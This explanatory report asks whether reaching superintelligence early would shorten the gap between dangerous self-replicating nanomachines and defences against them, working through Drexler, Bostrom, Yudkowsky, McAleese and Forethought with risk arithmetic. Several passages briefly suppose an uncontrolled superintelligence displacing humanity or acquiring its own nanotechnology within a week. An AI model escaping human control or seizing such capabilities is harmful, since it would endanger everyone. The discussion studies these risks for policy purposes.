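# Would faster AI shorten the gap between dangerous nanoreplicators and defences against them?

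## Self-replicating nanomachines, defences against them and the gap between the two

Molecular nanotechnology, sometimes called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making products with nanoscale machines that would place molecules precisely. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a bacterium is roughly a thousand nanometres long.) Its central device is the assembler, a programmable machine that would bond molecules into almost any stable structure. Such assemblers exist only in calculations and drawings.

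Nanomachines concern people who study catastrophic risk because a machine that can build almost anything might also build copies of itself. If someone released such a machine outdoors, it might multiply faster than anyone could destroy it. Defences seem possible in principle, but they look harder to build than the machines they would have to stop, so dangerous machines may exist for a period before defences do. People disagree about whether faster progress in artificial intelligence (AI) would shorten that period.

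### Assemblers and the arithmetic of copying

Living cells already contain programmable molecular machines. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Molecular engineering* (1981) that the ability to design new proteins would open a path to machinery that positions reactive groups, the parts of molecules that form bonds, with atomic precision. He described this path for general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Engineers would first make machines out of protein, then use those to make tougher machines out of metal, ceramic or diamond. Some of the tougher machines would be assemblers, which would hold a workpiece and repeatedly bond small molecules to chosen spots on it. Unlike a ribosome, which can add only to the end of a chain, an assembler could add anywhere on a solid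 object, so it could make rigid parts such as gears and bearings.

In *Existential Risks*, a philosopher's survey of ways humanity could end, Bostrom (2002) defines an assembler as a device that can build a large range of three-dimensional structures to atomic precision, given a detailed specification, feedstock chemicals and energy. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that Drexler himself denied that assemblers could build everything that could exist.

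To copy itself, an assembler arm needs instructions, a device to read them, machinery to process raw chemicals and probably a small computer. Drexler estimated that such a system would contain under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. He supposed that the system would place a million atoms a second, about the rate at which a fast enzyme processes molecules. At that rate it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or just under 17 minutes.

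If a machine and all its copies each make a new copy every 1,000 seconds, the population doubles 36 times in ten hours, growing from one machine to $2^{36}$, or about 68.7 billion. After five hours there are only $2^{18}$, about 262,000, which together would still be too small to see. Nearly all the growth comes at the end, so a defence that somebody starts to build after noticing the problem is likely to come too late.

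Drexler extended the calculation to a ton of replicators in less than a day and more than the mass of the Earth in less than two days. He added that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before then. The figures illustrate doubling, not how fast anything would spread outdoors, where food, energy and waste heat would all limit growth. Bacteria double about as quickly under good conditions, but they don't sustain that rate in nature.

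### Dangerous replicators, by accident and on purpose

A nanoreplicator is a nanomachine that can copy itself. Most imaginable nanoreplicators would be harmless outside a factory. In this report, a dangerous nanoreplicator is one that can copy itself in the natural environment without human help.

Drexler's examples were artificial "plants" that crowd out real ones because their leaves collect sunlight as well as solar cells do, and omnivorous artificial "bacteria" that blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Nanotechnology enthusiasts were already calling this the "gray goo problem". Freitas and Merkle reprint a list from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology of what such a device would need. It would have to move through the environment, protected by a shell against ultraviolet light and stray chemicals. It would also need a full set of blueprints with computers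 to interpret them, a metabolism to break down whatever it met into simple feedstock, and the means to turn that feedstock into new machinery. A device inside a factory needs only the last of these, because the factory can supply the rest.

That list makes an accident look improbable, since nobody would develop all five difficult capabilities by mistake. The Center concluded that molecular manufacturing carries no risk at all of accidental gray goo. Drexler had been more cautious in 1986, but he also thought accidents manageable. Engineers could give replicators counters that stop them after a fixed number of copies, or make them depend on a synthetic "vitamin" that does not occur in nature. Redundant instructions and repair mechanisms could keep them from mutating. He considered theft and abuse a greater problem than accidents, because the safeguards would then have to hold against intelligent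 opponents.

Bostrom also ranks deliberate misuse well ahead of accident, but he adds a risk that the Center's flat assurance leaves out. A government that builds foraging replicators as weapons has already done the difficult integration on purpose, and it can then lose control of them by accident, much as large nuclear arsenals on high alert create a risk of accidental war.

The Center saw almost no military or commercial reason to release a dangerous replicator deliberately and only limited use for one in terrorism, but it took seriously the risk of blackmail and of hobbyists like those who spread computer viruses for the sake of it. Bostrom worries about what happens once the means to build replicators are widespread. Replicators would not require the rare isotopes or the large plants, which inspectors can find, that nuclear weapons do, and a single release might be enough to cause a disaster.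 The argument about AI and nanotechnology is therefore mostly about deliberate release, and engineering precautions against accidents do little to settle it.

### Active shields and sealed laboratories

Freitas and Merkle trace fears of runaway machines back to the 1910s, but they credit Drexler's *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of safeguards for molecular ones. Drexler believed that attempts to suppress nanotechnology would fail. Biochemistry leads to it in small steps, each with a medical, military or economic benefit, so there is no natural place to stop, and inspectors could not find microscopic devices. He thought people would eventually have to live with untrustworthy replicators.

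He proposed an active shield, a deployed defensive system that finds and destroys dangerous replicators. He compared it to the white blood cells of the immune system and contrasted it with a wall, which only keeps things out and can eventually be breached by an organised attacker. A shield would have to cope with anything intelligent people could design against it, including things its builders had never seen.

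Drexler offered two reasons to think such a shield possible. First, after a billion years of contest, living things still defend themselves against viruses and bacteria, which are also molecular replicators. Second, defenders have prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge, and the first group to build assemblers (the "leading force") would probably use its advantage to stop rivals from catching up. The shield would then have to stop only what someone could gather in secret.

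Both reasons have weaknesses. Drexler conceded that immune systems fail often, and a species survives those failures because they kill only individuals. If a shield over the whole biosphere failed, there might be no chance to try again. The strategic argument depends on one group being dominant, and Drexler thought the outcome of an open arms race between equals was hard to predict. Bostrom similarly argues that even a working defence against terrorists would leave the danger of an arms race between states that both have nanotechnology. In this debate, "adequate defences" therefore tends to mean defences adequate against a small or hidden attacker.

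Developing a shield could require making the replicators it is meant to stop, so Drexler proposed doing this work in sealed assembler laboratories. He pictured a thumb-sized device that plugs into a computer. Its central work space would be no wider than a human hair but could hold millions of assemblers. Around it would be layers of sensors, diamond composite and a small incendiary charge. Any breach from inside or outside would trigger the charge and vaporise the contents, so only information could leave the laboratory. Researchers, hobbyists and automated design systems could then test shields against replicators in a long series of contained experiments. Promising shields would go on to trials in Earthlike environments in space.

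Meanwhile the public would have "limited assemblers", which make only the products they are programmed to make. These would give people the economic benefits and remove much of the motive for developing unrestricted ones. The leading force might also destroy the records of how it built its first assemblers. Drexler saw these measures as a temporary way to gain time to develop, test and build the shields.

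### Design-ahead and automated engineering

Much of the time pressure in Drexler's account comes from what he called design-ahead, which means designing devices before the tools to build them exist. Leonardo da Vinci drew workable ball bearings about three hundred years before anyone could make parts precise enough to use them. With molecular machines, the wait could be much shorter and there could be many more designs. Once assemblers looked imminent, companies and governments would have the simulation software and a strong reason to prepare. When the first assembler worked, they could start building from years of stored designs almost at once.

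The stored designs might include replicators. Bostrom imagines plans for dangerous ones already circulating on the Internet when a laboratory completes its first assembler. Drexler hoped the designs would include shields too, but he did not think this would close the gap. A dangerous replicator is far simpler to design than a system that can thwart it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. Shields also require assembler-built parts, which nobody can make until dangerous replicators are already possible. He concluded that even vigorous preparation would probably not prevent "a time of danger".

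Drexler expected AI software to take over more and more of engineering, first by testing designs and then by generating them. His example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that evolved fleets for a naval war game and, with Lenat's help, won the national championship in 1981 and 1982. Drexler thought later systems of this type would invent molecular machines. Automated engineering would bring the assembler sooner and "increase the leap that follows", because more designs would be ready when it arrived.

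So the same tool would speed up both the danger and the preparation for it. Drexler hoped that the leading force, if it had engineering systems a million times faster than human engineers, could put the equivalent of a million years of engineering into its shields in a single year. This assumes that the year is available and that design, rather than testing and construction, limits progress on the shields.

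Nanotechnology could also hasten AI. Drexler suggested that researchers could use molecular machines to map a brain and reproduce its neural patterns in faster hardware, without understanding how the patterns produce thought. This is close to what later authors call uploading, which means scanning a particular brain and running its processes on a computer. Since each technology could hasten the other, the order in which they arrive is a separate question.

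In these passages AI is a tool that does what its operators ask, though Drexler knew that it might not. In the same chapter that introduces gray goo, he warns that advanced AI systems could displace humanity if people do not prepare properly.

### The vulnerability window

The vulnerability window is the time between when dangerous replicators first become available and when adequate defences are deployed. Both the start and the end of this window need to be defined carefully.

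The window opens when somebody could make and release a dangerous replicator. Given design-ahead, that might be very soon after the first assembler. The risk need not be high at first, though, because few people could exploit the window while one careful group holds all the assemblers. Bostrom worries more as the technology spreads to "rogue nations", hate groups and eventually lone individuals. Sealed laboratories and secrecy would leave the window open but make its early part less dangerous.

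The gap closes when a shield against dangerous replicators is deployed, which may be long after it is invented. A shield has been invented once a design reliably defeats replicators in tests. To deploy it, someone has to manufacture it in quantity, spread it through soil, sea and air, keep it supplied with energy, and get it to tell dangerous replicators from ordinary living things. Governments also have to agree to release it. Freitas and Merkle judge that effective countermeasures are feasible, but that both developing and deploying them will take significant effort. They also record the reaction of Bill Joy, a prominent critic of nanotechnology, who found the idea of a global nanotechnological shield so dangerous that he could not imagine anyone attempting to deploy it. If he was right about that, a working design could go unused and the gap would remain open.

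Drexler asked whether people would develop "monster technologies" before or after the "cage technologies" that could hold them. He advised speeding up some developments and slowing down others. Bostrom later called this policy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that protection comes first. People who accept the policy can still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down AI.

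Bostrom makes the disputed claim that superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in almost every field, would shorten the vulnerability window by speeding up progress in nanotechnology. The claim assumes that people can control the superintelligence, but his paper also lists a badly programmed one among the possible causes of human extinction.

Bostrom argues that superintelligence should come early, because humanity must face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with many other dangers, including those of nanotechnology. Those who favour slower AI reply that haste raises the chance of losing control of the AI, and that people should use the extra time to build defences first. Sceptics of the nanotechnological danger think that dangerous replicators are unlikely, unnecessary or far off. If they are right, there would be little nanotechnological danger for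 an early superintelligence to prevent. They can cite Drexler, among others, who by 2004 had come to regard self-replicating machines as unnecessary for molecular manufacturing.

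## The case for reaching superintelligence before nanotechnology

*Existential Risks* makes this argument in about half a page. Bostrom begins by saying that governments probably can't stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while there are many independent powers and little surveillance. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can work even if a few factories cheat, but a ban on dangerous replicators would have to prevent every violation.

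Because he doubts that bans would hold, Bostrom relies on differential technological development instead. For nanotechnology, that means having defences in place before many independent powers can attack. He then names superintelligence as a technology worth hurrying, because it could help against a broad range of dangers. His argument about nanotechnology has three premises:

1. Humanity will have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point, whatever happens with other technologies.
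2. Superintelligence would make progress in nanotechnology much faster, and this would shorten the vulnerability window.
3. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to reduce the dangers of superintelligence.

He concludes that superintelligence should come early, and in particular before nanotechnology. (He allows one possible exception, for people who think it important to reach superintelligence by uploading, which nanotechnology would make much easier.)

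All of this is about a superintelligence that people control. If nobody controls it, faster progress in nanotechnology is no comfort.

Superintelligence could also come late and still arrive before nanotechnology, if nanotechnology develops very slowly. Bostrom says superintelligence would help with other dangers too, but his reasons concerning nanotechnology are about which of the two comes first. They support hurrying only if nanotechnology would otherwise arrive first.

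The premise that humanity must face superintelligence anyway follows from his doubt that bans can suppress a valuable technology forever. If they can't, somebody will eventually build superintelligence. He wouldn't regard a permanent halt to technology as an escape either, because he counts "technological arrest" as an existential disaster, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. But even if people must face this danger eventually, it doesn't follow that it is equally bad whenever they face it.

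A shorter window would reduce the time that states have to enforce the restrictions Bostrom thinks are necessary. Once a leading laboratory has an assembler, he wants a coalition of states to restrict how anyone uses assemblers and to monitor compliance. The coalition would press reluctant nations to join and, as a last resort, use force against them. It would have to keep doing this until somebody has deployed reliable defences. A coalition might manage that for a year, but it is much harder to imagine one lasting for thirty.

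Bostrom doesn't discuss one difficulty with this premise. He says elsewhere in the same section that a development which helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes it. Faster progress across nanotechnology seems to be such a development, since it would bring the replicators sooner as well as the shields. The premise therefore needs a further assumption, either that superintelligence would help defenders more than attackers or that whoever controls it would be both responsible and well ahead.

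In 2002 Bostrom roughly ranked the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, from most to least probable. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. A shorter gap between dangerous nanoreplicators and defences against them will appeal to anyone who ranks nanotechnology that high.

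### Which technology helps with the other

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent years researching how to make advanced AI safe, also concluded that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology, but for slightly different reasons. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that the best order depends on whether each technology would help people deal with the other, and has little to do with how dangerous each is in itself.

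He thinks AI would help considerably if it is what he calls Friendly AI, meaning AI whose goals are good for people and stay that way. He can't see how nanotechnology would make Friendly AI any easier to develop, and it might make things worse by supplying enormous computers, which would make AI easier to build but no easier to make Friendly. People who succeed with AI first can use it to help with nanotechnology, while people who get nanotechnology first, and survive, still have to solve the whole problem of AI. He applies the same reasoning to any technology that carries a catastrophic risk and doesn't affect how hard AI is to develop. All else being equal, he thinks people should deal with AI first.

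Yudkowsky also argues that AI's help would be valuable because, as Drexler also thinks, attack is usually easier than defence. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and even now no shield can stop a nuclear explosion. He says people who plan to build nanotechnological shields before weapons have set themselves an "intrinsically difficult problem". If he is right, humanity could remain in the vulnerability window for a long time without AI.

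He also points out that a single well-funded group can speed up a technology, but slowing one down takes the cooperation of most of the people involved, and abandoning one usually takes everyone's. Someone who wants AI to come before nanotechnology will therefore find it easier to speed up AI than to slow down nanotechnology.

These arguments don't justify building AI in a hurry. Yudkowsky compares a success with AI to a success with nanotechnology, and he doesn't claim that an earlier attempt at AI is as likely to succeed as a later one. In the same chapter he insists that nobody can invent Friendliness at the last minute and add it to a finished design, because it takes years of prior work. He also imagines an uncontrolled AI acquiring its own molecular nanotechnology within about a week. In that case AI would have come first, and people would face the worst of both dangers together.

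### The arithmetic of two risks

A made-up example shows how the argument works and how much it depends on the numbers. Suppose nanotechnology has a 20% chance of ending humanity if people face it without AI, and building superintelligence has a 30% chance of ending humanity. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and its chance of doing so is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%.

Suppose instead that superintelligence comes first. There is still a 30% chance that it ends in disaster. In the other 70% of cases, people control it and use it to cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2%. The chance of surviving both is 0.7 × 0.98, or 68.6%. Changing the order raises the chance of survival by 12.6 percentage points, even though superintelligence is the more dangerous of the two technologies.

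This example assumes that the AI risk is 30% in either order. If people hurry to reach superintelligence first, they will have less time to learn how to control it, so the risk may be higher. The advantage of putting superintelligence first disappears when $(1 - a) \times 0.98 = 0.56$, where $a$ is the AI risk in the hurried case, which gives an $a$ of about 43%. So in this example, superintelligence first is safer as long as hurrying adds less than about 13 percentage points to the risk of losing control.

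The case for reaching superintelligence first has a much smaller margin if nanotechnology is less dangerous. Every case in the table uses an AI risk of 30% and the assumption that controlled AI removes nine-tenths of the nanotechnology risk.

| Nanotechnology risk without AI | Risk with controlled AI | Survival if nanotechnology comes first | Survival if superintelligence comes first | AI risk at which the advantage disappears |
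|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 56.0% | 68.6% | 42.9% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 66.5% | 69.7% | 33.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 30.6% |

In the bottom row, less than one extra percentage point of AI risk would cancel the benefit. Someone who thinks dangerous replicators very unlikely could accept all three of Bostrom's premises and still see almost no reason to hurry.

### A forecast that failed

Yudkowsky had earlier held a much more urgent version of the argument. In 1999 he forecast a nanotechnological war some time between 2003 and 2015. If that was right, there was very little time to build a superintelligence before the weapons arrived, and he wanted to build one as fast as possible. (He has since come to oppose building superintelligence.)

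The forecast war didn't happen, and nobody has yet built an assembler. If Yudkowsky had succeeded in rushing to superintelligence, humanity would have taken the whole risk of it early, with less knowledge of how to control it, to escape a danger that wasn't there. The forecast's failure is good evidence against rushing to superintelligence because someone has confidently predicted a date for nanotechnology.

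One bad forecast is only weak evidence that dangerous replicators are impossible or won't arrive later. It also doesn't weaken the 2008 argument, which contains no dates and is only about which technology should come first if both are coming. But slow progress in nanotechnology does change what follows from that argument, because it makes AI more likely to come first without anybody pushing it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected strong AI to help defend people against nanotechnology, but he saw no purely technical way to guarantee protection against strong AI itself. In 2012, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested an "AI Nanny", a system only somewhat more intelligent than people, with wide powers of surveillance. It would hold back dangerous technologies and delay full superintelligence until people understood it better. This might provide much of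 the protection that Bostrom hopes for without requiring an AI far more intelligent than people, though people would still have to control the Nanny and live under its supervision.

### State risks and step risks

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time people spend in some condition. The risk of an asteroid strike is a state risk, because each further year without a defence adds a little to it. People face a step risk once, when they go through a transition, and going faster doesn't necessarily reduce it. Bostrom's example is a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't make the crossing half as dangerous.

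The vulnerability window is a state risk. Suppose that in each year of the window there is a 2% chance that somebody releases a replicator that nobody can stop. A superintelligence that shortened the window from eleven years to one would then cut the risk of such a release from about 20% to 2%, which would fit the figures in the two-risk example. Creating superintelligence is more like the minefield. Doing it sooner doesn't make it safer, and may make it more dangerous if people have less time to prepare.

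Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology. People would then face mainly the risks of superintelligence, whereas if nanotechnology came first they would eventually face the risks of both. He thought this could justify hastening superintelligence even if it were the most dangerous technology. But he also made explicit an assumption he had left unstated in 2002, that the risk of creating superintelligence is the same whenever people create it. If the risk falls over time because researchers are learning to control such systems, a later date might be better.

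A little mathematics shows how the two kinds of risk trade off. Let $n$ be the yearly state risk while people wait, $p_0$ the risk of disaster if they build superintelligence today, and $r$ the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. Suppose too that a controlled superintelligence would end the state risk completely. If people build it after $t$ years, humanity's chance of survival is

$$S(t) = e^{-nt}\left(1 - p_0 e^{-rt}\right).$$

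As people wait, their chance of surviving the state risk falls and their chance of surviving the AI risk rises. If the AI risk starts at 30% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, a state risk of 2% a year makes survival most likely with a wait of about six years. With a state risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 33 years.

Even six years may be too few, because nanotechnology contributes nothing to $n$ until somebody could build a dangerous replicator. Waiting before then carries no nanotechnological risk. The window gives people a reason to hurry only if it is open or about to open, as Yudkowsky thought it was in 1999.

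### Bostrom's timing model of 2026

More than twenty years after the first paper, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculated how long people should wait before developing superintelligence under many different assumptions. Nanotechnology no longer has a special place in his argument. The main reason not to wait is now that people are dying of ageing and disease, at a rate he puts at 170,000 a day. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, where the patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for too long.

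He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. (Global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.) A controlled superintelligence, he supposes, would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which would give an average of about 1,400 more years. If $x$ is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

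$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would only raise the remaining 40 years to 60, the limit drops to 33%.

Bostrom then lets people choose a date. Each person has a yearly risk of death of $m_0 = 1/40$ before the launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ after a successful one. The chance that a launch kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and falls at a rate $r$ as safety research advances. Expected remaining years of life are then highest at

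$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right),$$

or immediately, if the expression in the large brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% of its value each year, the best wait is 9.4 years. By then the risk is still about 19%.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* repeats the calculation with assumptions that many people would find more realistic. These are that the future is discounted by 3% a year, that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, and that extra years are worth less to people who already have many. The figures below come from the paper's tables and are all for the case where the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row adds one assumption to those in the row above.

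| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% yearly discount | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

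The waits are long only when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses slowly or moderately. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough. If there is no progress, waiting doesn't reduce the risk, and in the basic model it is best to launch immediately even at a 95% risk. On the assumptions in the last row, people who start with a risk of 50% or 80% and wait for the best moment still launch with about a one-in-five chance that everyone dies.

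We can add nanotechnology to this model by raising the yearly risk of death before launch. Suppose replicators add a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and a controlled superintelligence would end that danger. In the basic model, with a 50% AI risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait drops from 9.4 years to about 6.8. Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous around the time advanced AI appears, though his examples are bioweapons, drones and war. When he doubles the yearly risk of death, the best waits shorten somewhat, and he notes that a greater danger would shorten them more.

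Another version of the model separates the time before anyone has a system capable of superintelligence from a deliberate pause after that. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest right after such a system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it in their work. In the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about the first four months of the pause, 25% a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year until the system arrives in five years, the best pause is 1.3 years. If people could also choose how soon the system arrives, the best choice in the model would be to have it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years.

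He doesn't treat this as a recommendation, partly because nobody has full control over the date and trying to change it could go badly. A pause might come too early to be useful and make people unwilling to pause again. It might also drive the work underground or into less careful countries. And it would leave the world exposed for longer to dangers unrelated to AI that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce, which is the part of the 2002 argument that remains.

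The most controversial feature of Bostrom's paper is that it counts only the interests of people who are alive now. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds this especially surprising because much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. Häggström also thinks the restriction gives Bostrom an excuse, because if anyone objects that the conclusions are reckless, Bostrom can answer that they follow from only one ethical viewpoint and aren't his advice.

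Häggström doubts that even people alive today want what is good for them according to the model. He expects that most would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

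Readers made similar complaints when Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online. One predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison as a general reason to speed up, then retreat to the narrow calculation when challenged. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the viewpoint of existing people the correct one, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. When a reader objected that such a central assumption should have been stated more prominently, Bostrom answered that it was in the title. He added that governments and voters usually take an even narrower view, since they care relatively little about people in other countries.

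Another reader based an objection on one of the paper's footnotes, where Bostrom says the risk figure could also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. The simple model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest very long lives. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only how average life expectancy changes, not what risk is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead.

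How long it is best to wait also depends heavily on the choice of viewpoint. Bostrom's rule of thumb in 2002 was to maximise the chance that humanity avoids existential disaster. Under that rule, deaths from old age are no reason to hurry, and the only drawback of waiting is the danger to humanity as a whole. If the AI risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and all other dangers to humanity, including nanotechnology, total 0.1% a year, the survival formula for state and step risks gives a best wait of about 38 years, compared with 9.4 in the 2026 model. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work had already found that very long delays could be best on this wider view if they make extinction less likely.

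## The case for slowing AI and building defences first

People who want slower AI can accept most of what Bostrom says about nanotechnology and still oppose hurrying to build superintelligence. They think hurrying makes it more likely that nobody will control the superintelligence, and that even a controlled one might speed up research so much that governments couldn't keep up. They also think people can develop defences sooner without speeding up AI in general.

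### What a year of delay buys

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) asked what arrival date for superintelligence would minimise the total risk of existential catastrophe. Most work on the timing of superintelligence is about predicting when it will arrive.

A year's delay gives researchers another year to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue goals that are good for people, but it also means another year of exposure to other dangers. Delay lowers total risk if the extra research removes more risk than the extra exposure adds. (Like Bostrom, McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end the other dangers.)

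To apply this condition, McAleese had to guess how fast alignment research reduces the risk. He thought a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is between his figure of 90% or more for a world where nobody has worked on alignment and the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10% for AI over the whole century if people work hard on the problem. He then guessed that each year of research would lower the risk by one percentage point, so alignment would take about 50 years to solve. He assumed a constant rate, although progress might slow down as researchers use up the easy ideas, or speed up as more people join them and the systems they study become more like the ones that matter.

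For the other dangers he used Ord's estimates from *The Precipice* (2020). The last column of the table simply divides them by 100.

| Danger | Chance of existential catastrophe in a century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural events | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
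| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Unforeseen man-made dangers | 1 in 30 | 0.03% |
| Other man-made dangers | 1 in 50 | 0.02% |

The dangers ranging from asteroids to environmental damage are state risks, which build up over time. Together they add about 0.003% a year, and McAleese thinks a year of alignment research would remove about 300 times as much risk. He says that if these were the only threats, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years with little extra risk.

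Engineered pandemics and the two rows below them in the table add up to about 8% over the century. Nanotechnology has no separate figure. McAleese notes that 8% is close to Ord's 10% for AI, and says that hurrying might be right if the risk from other new technologies is larger than the risk from AI or is growing. But McAleese's own condition requires comparing yearly changes in risk, which the totals don't show. Averaged over a century, 8% is less than 0.1% a year, so a year of alignment research would still remove more than ten times as much risk as the delay adds.

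An average can mislead because the danger from a new technology may arrive all at once. Suppose humanity faces a single 5% chance of extinction if it reaches molecular nanotechnology without a superintelligence. On McAleese's figures, if a delay to AI lets nanotechnology arrive first, it has to last long enough for the extra alignment research to offset that 5% risk. That takes more than two and a half years if the AI risk starts at 50%, and nearly five years if it starts at 10%.

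McAleese accepts that the case for waiting weakens with time. If alignment research has diminishing returns, its yearly gain will eventually fall below the yearly risk that somebody creates another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

All these numbers are rough, but McAleese thinks they are good enough if they are within a factor of ten of the truth. Errors of that size wouldn't reverse the comparison with asteroids and nuclear war, where the margin is a factor of 300, but they could reverse the comparison with future technologies, where the margin is only a little over ten.

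A long delay might also make the arrival of AI more dangerous, because a war between great powers could break out first. Such a war probably wouldn't end humanity, but it would make agreements about AI much harder to reach and encourage governments to develop risky technologies recklessly. McAleese concludes that, while peace lasts, countries should put in place whatever needs a lot of cooperation.

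McAleese also worries about a hardware overhang, in which powerful computers are already cheap and plentiful when somebody works out how to build a superintelligence. Many organisations could then afford to build one, including some too small to have a safety team or attract an inspector's attention. In the worst case, anyone could do it on a personal computer. He would prefer to slow hardware progress too, though he admits that chipmakers have strong reasons to resist. The largest laboratories could instead buy so much hardware that one of them would be sure to build a superintelligence first, but that would probably make it arrive sooner and leave less time for alignment work.

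### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Yudkowsky went from wanting superintelligence as soon as possible to wanting nobody to build it. In the late 1990s he assumed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and do it, so he saw little reason to wait. In the early 2000s he decided that being intelligent doesn't give a machine good goals, and that people would have to design its goals. For years afterwards he still hoped someone would build a safe superintelligence, including in 2008, when he argued for dealing with AI before nanotechnology.

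By 2022 he was saying publicly that he expected the attempt to fail, because companies were making AI more capable much faster than anyone was learning to control it. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, the computations that produce the most capable AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He thought learning to build superintelligence safely could easily take thirty years. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

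Bostrom's argument about the order of the two technologies can still hold after this change, but it no longer matters much. In the made-up example, nanotechnology has a 20% chance of ending humanity without AI and a 2% chance with it. If the AI risk is raised to 95%, humanity's chance of surviving both technologies is 4.9% if superintelligence comes first and 4% if nanotechnology does. If nobody ever builds superintelligence, it is 80%. Anyone who thinks the AI risk is that high has a strong reason to challenge Bostrom's premise that humanity must face superintelligence eventually. An enforced worldwide ban is an attempt to make that premise false.

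Few people who have estimated the risk put it that high. McAleese cites two surveys of experts, one with an average estimate of 18% for an existential catastrophe and the other with a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome. Yudkowsky's confident forecast of a nanotechnological war is also a reason to treat his confidence about AI with some care. But the case for slowing down doesn't require his level of pessimism. If the risk from AI starts at 50%, as in McAleese's example, a year's delay that raises the chance of surviving AI to 51% is worthwhile unless other dangers add about 2% of risk in that year, and nanoreplicators don't yet add any.

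### A century of research in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the research organisation Forethought argues that even if alignment succeeds and people control their AI systems, they would still face a dangerous period, because research would speed up enormously and human decisions would not.

The argument starts with how much faster the number of AI systems can grow than the world's total research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year. The cost of running an AI model of a given quality falls about tenfold each year, and the computing hardware companies have for running models grows about 2.5-fold, so the number of AI systems at work can grow about 25-fold a year. This makes little difference to science while the systems can't do most of what researchers do. But once AI systems together do as much research as people do, the growth rate of total research effort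 will jump.

Discoveries grow more slowly than research effort, because the easiest ones come first and researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* allows for both effects and finds that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or to double roughly every year. In the paper's conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year after AI reaches parity with human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

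Most sciences also need experiments, and some of these, such as drug trials, can't be sped up by more thinking. To allow for this, Forethought raises the required growth to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. The size of this increase is a guess. Forethought expects mathematics and computational biology to speed up most, and fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments to speed up less.

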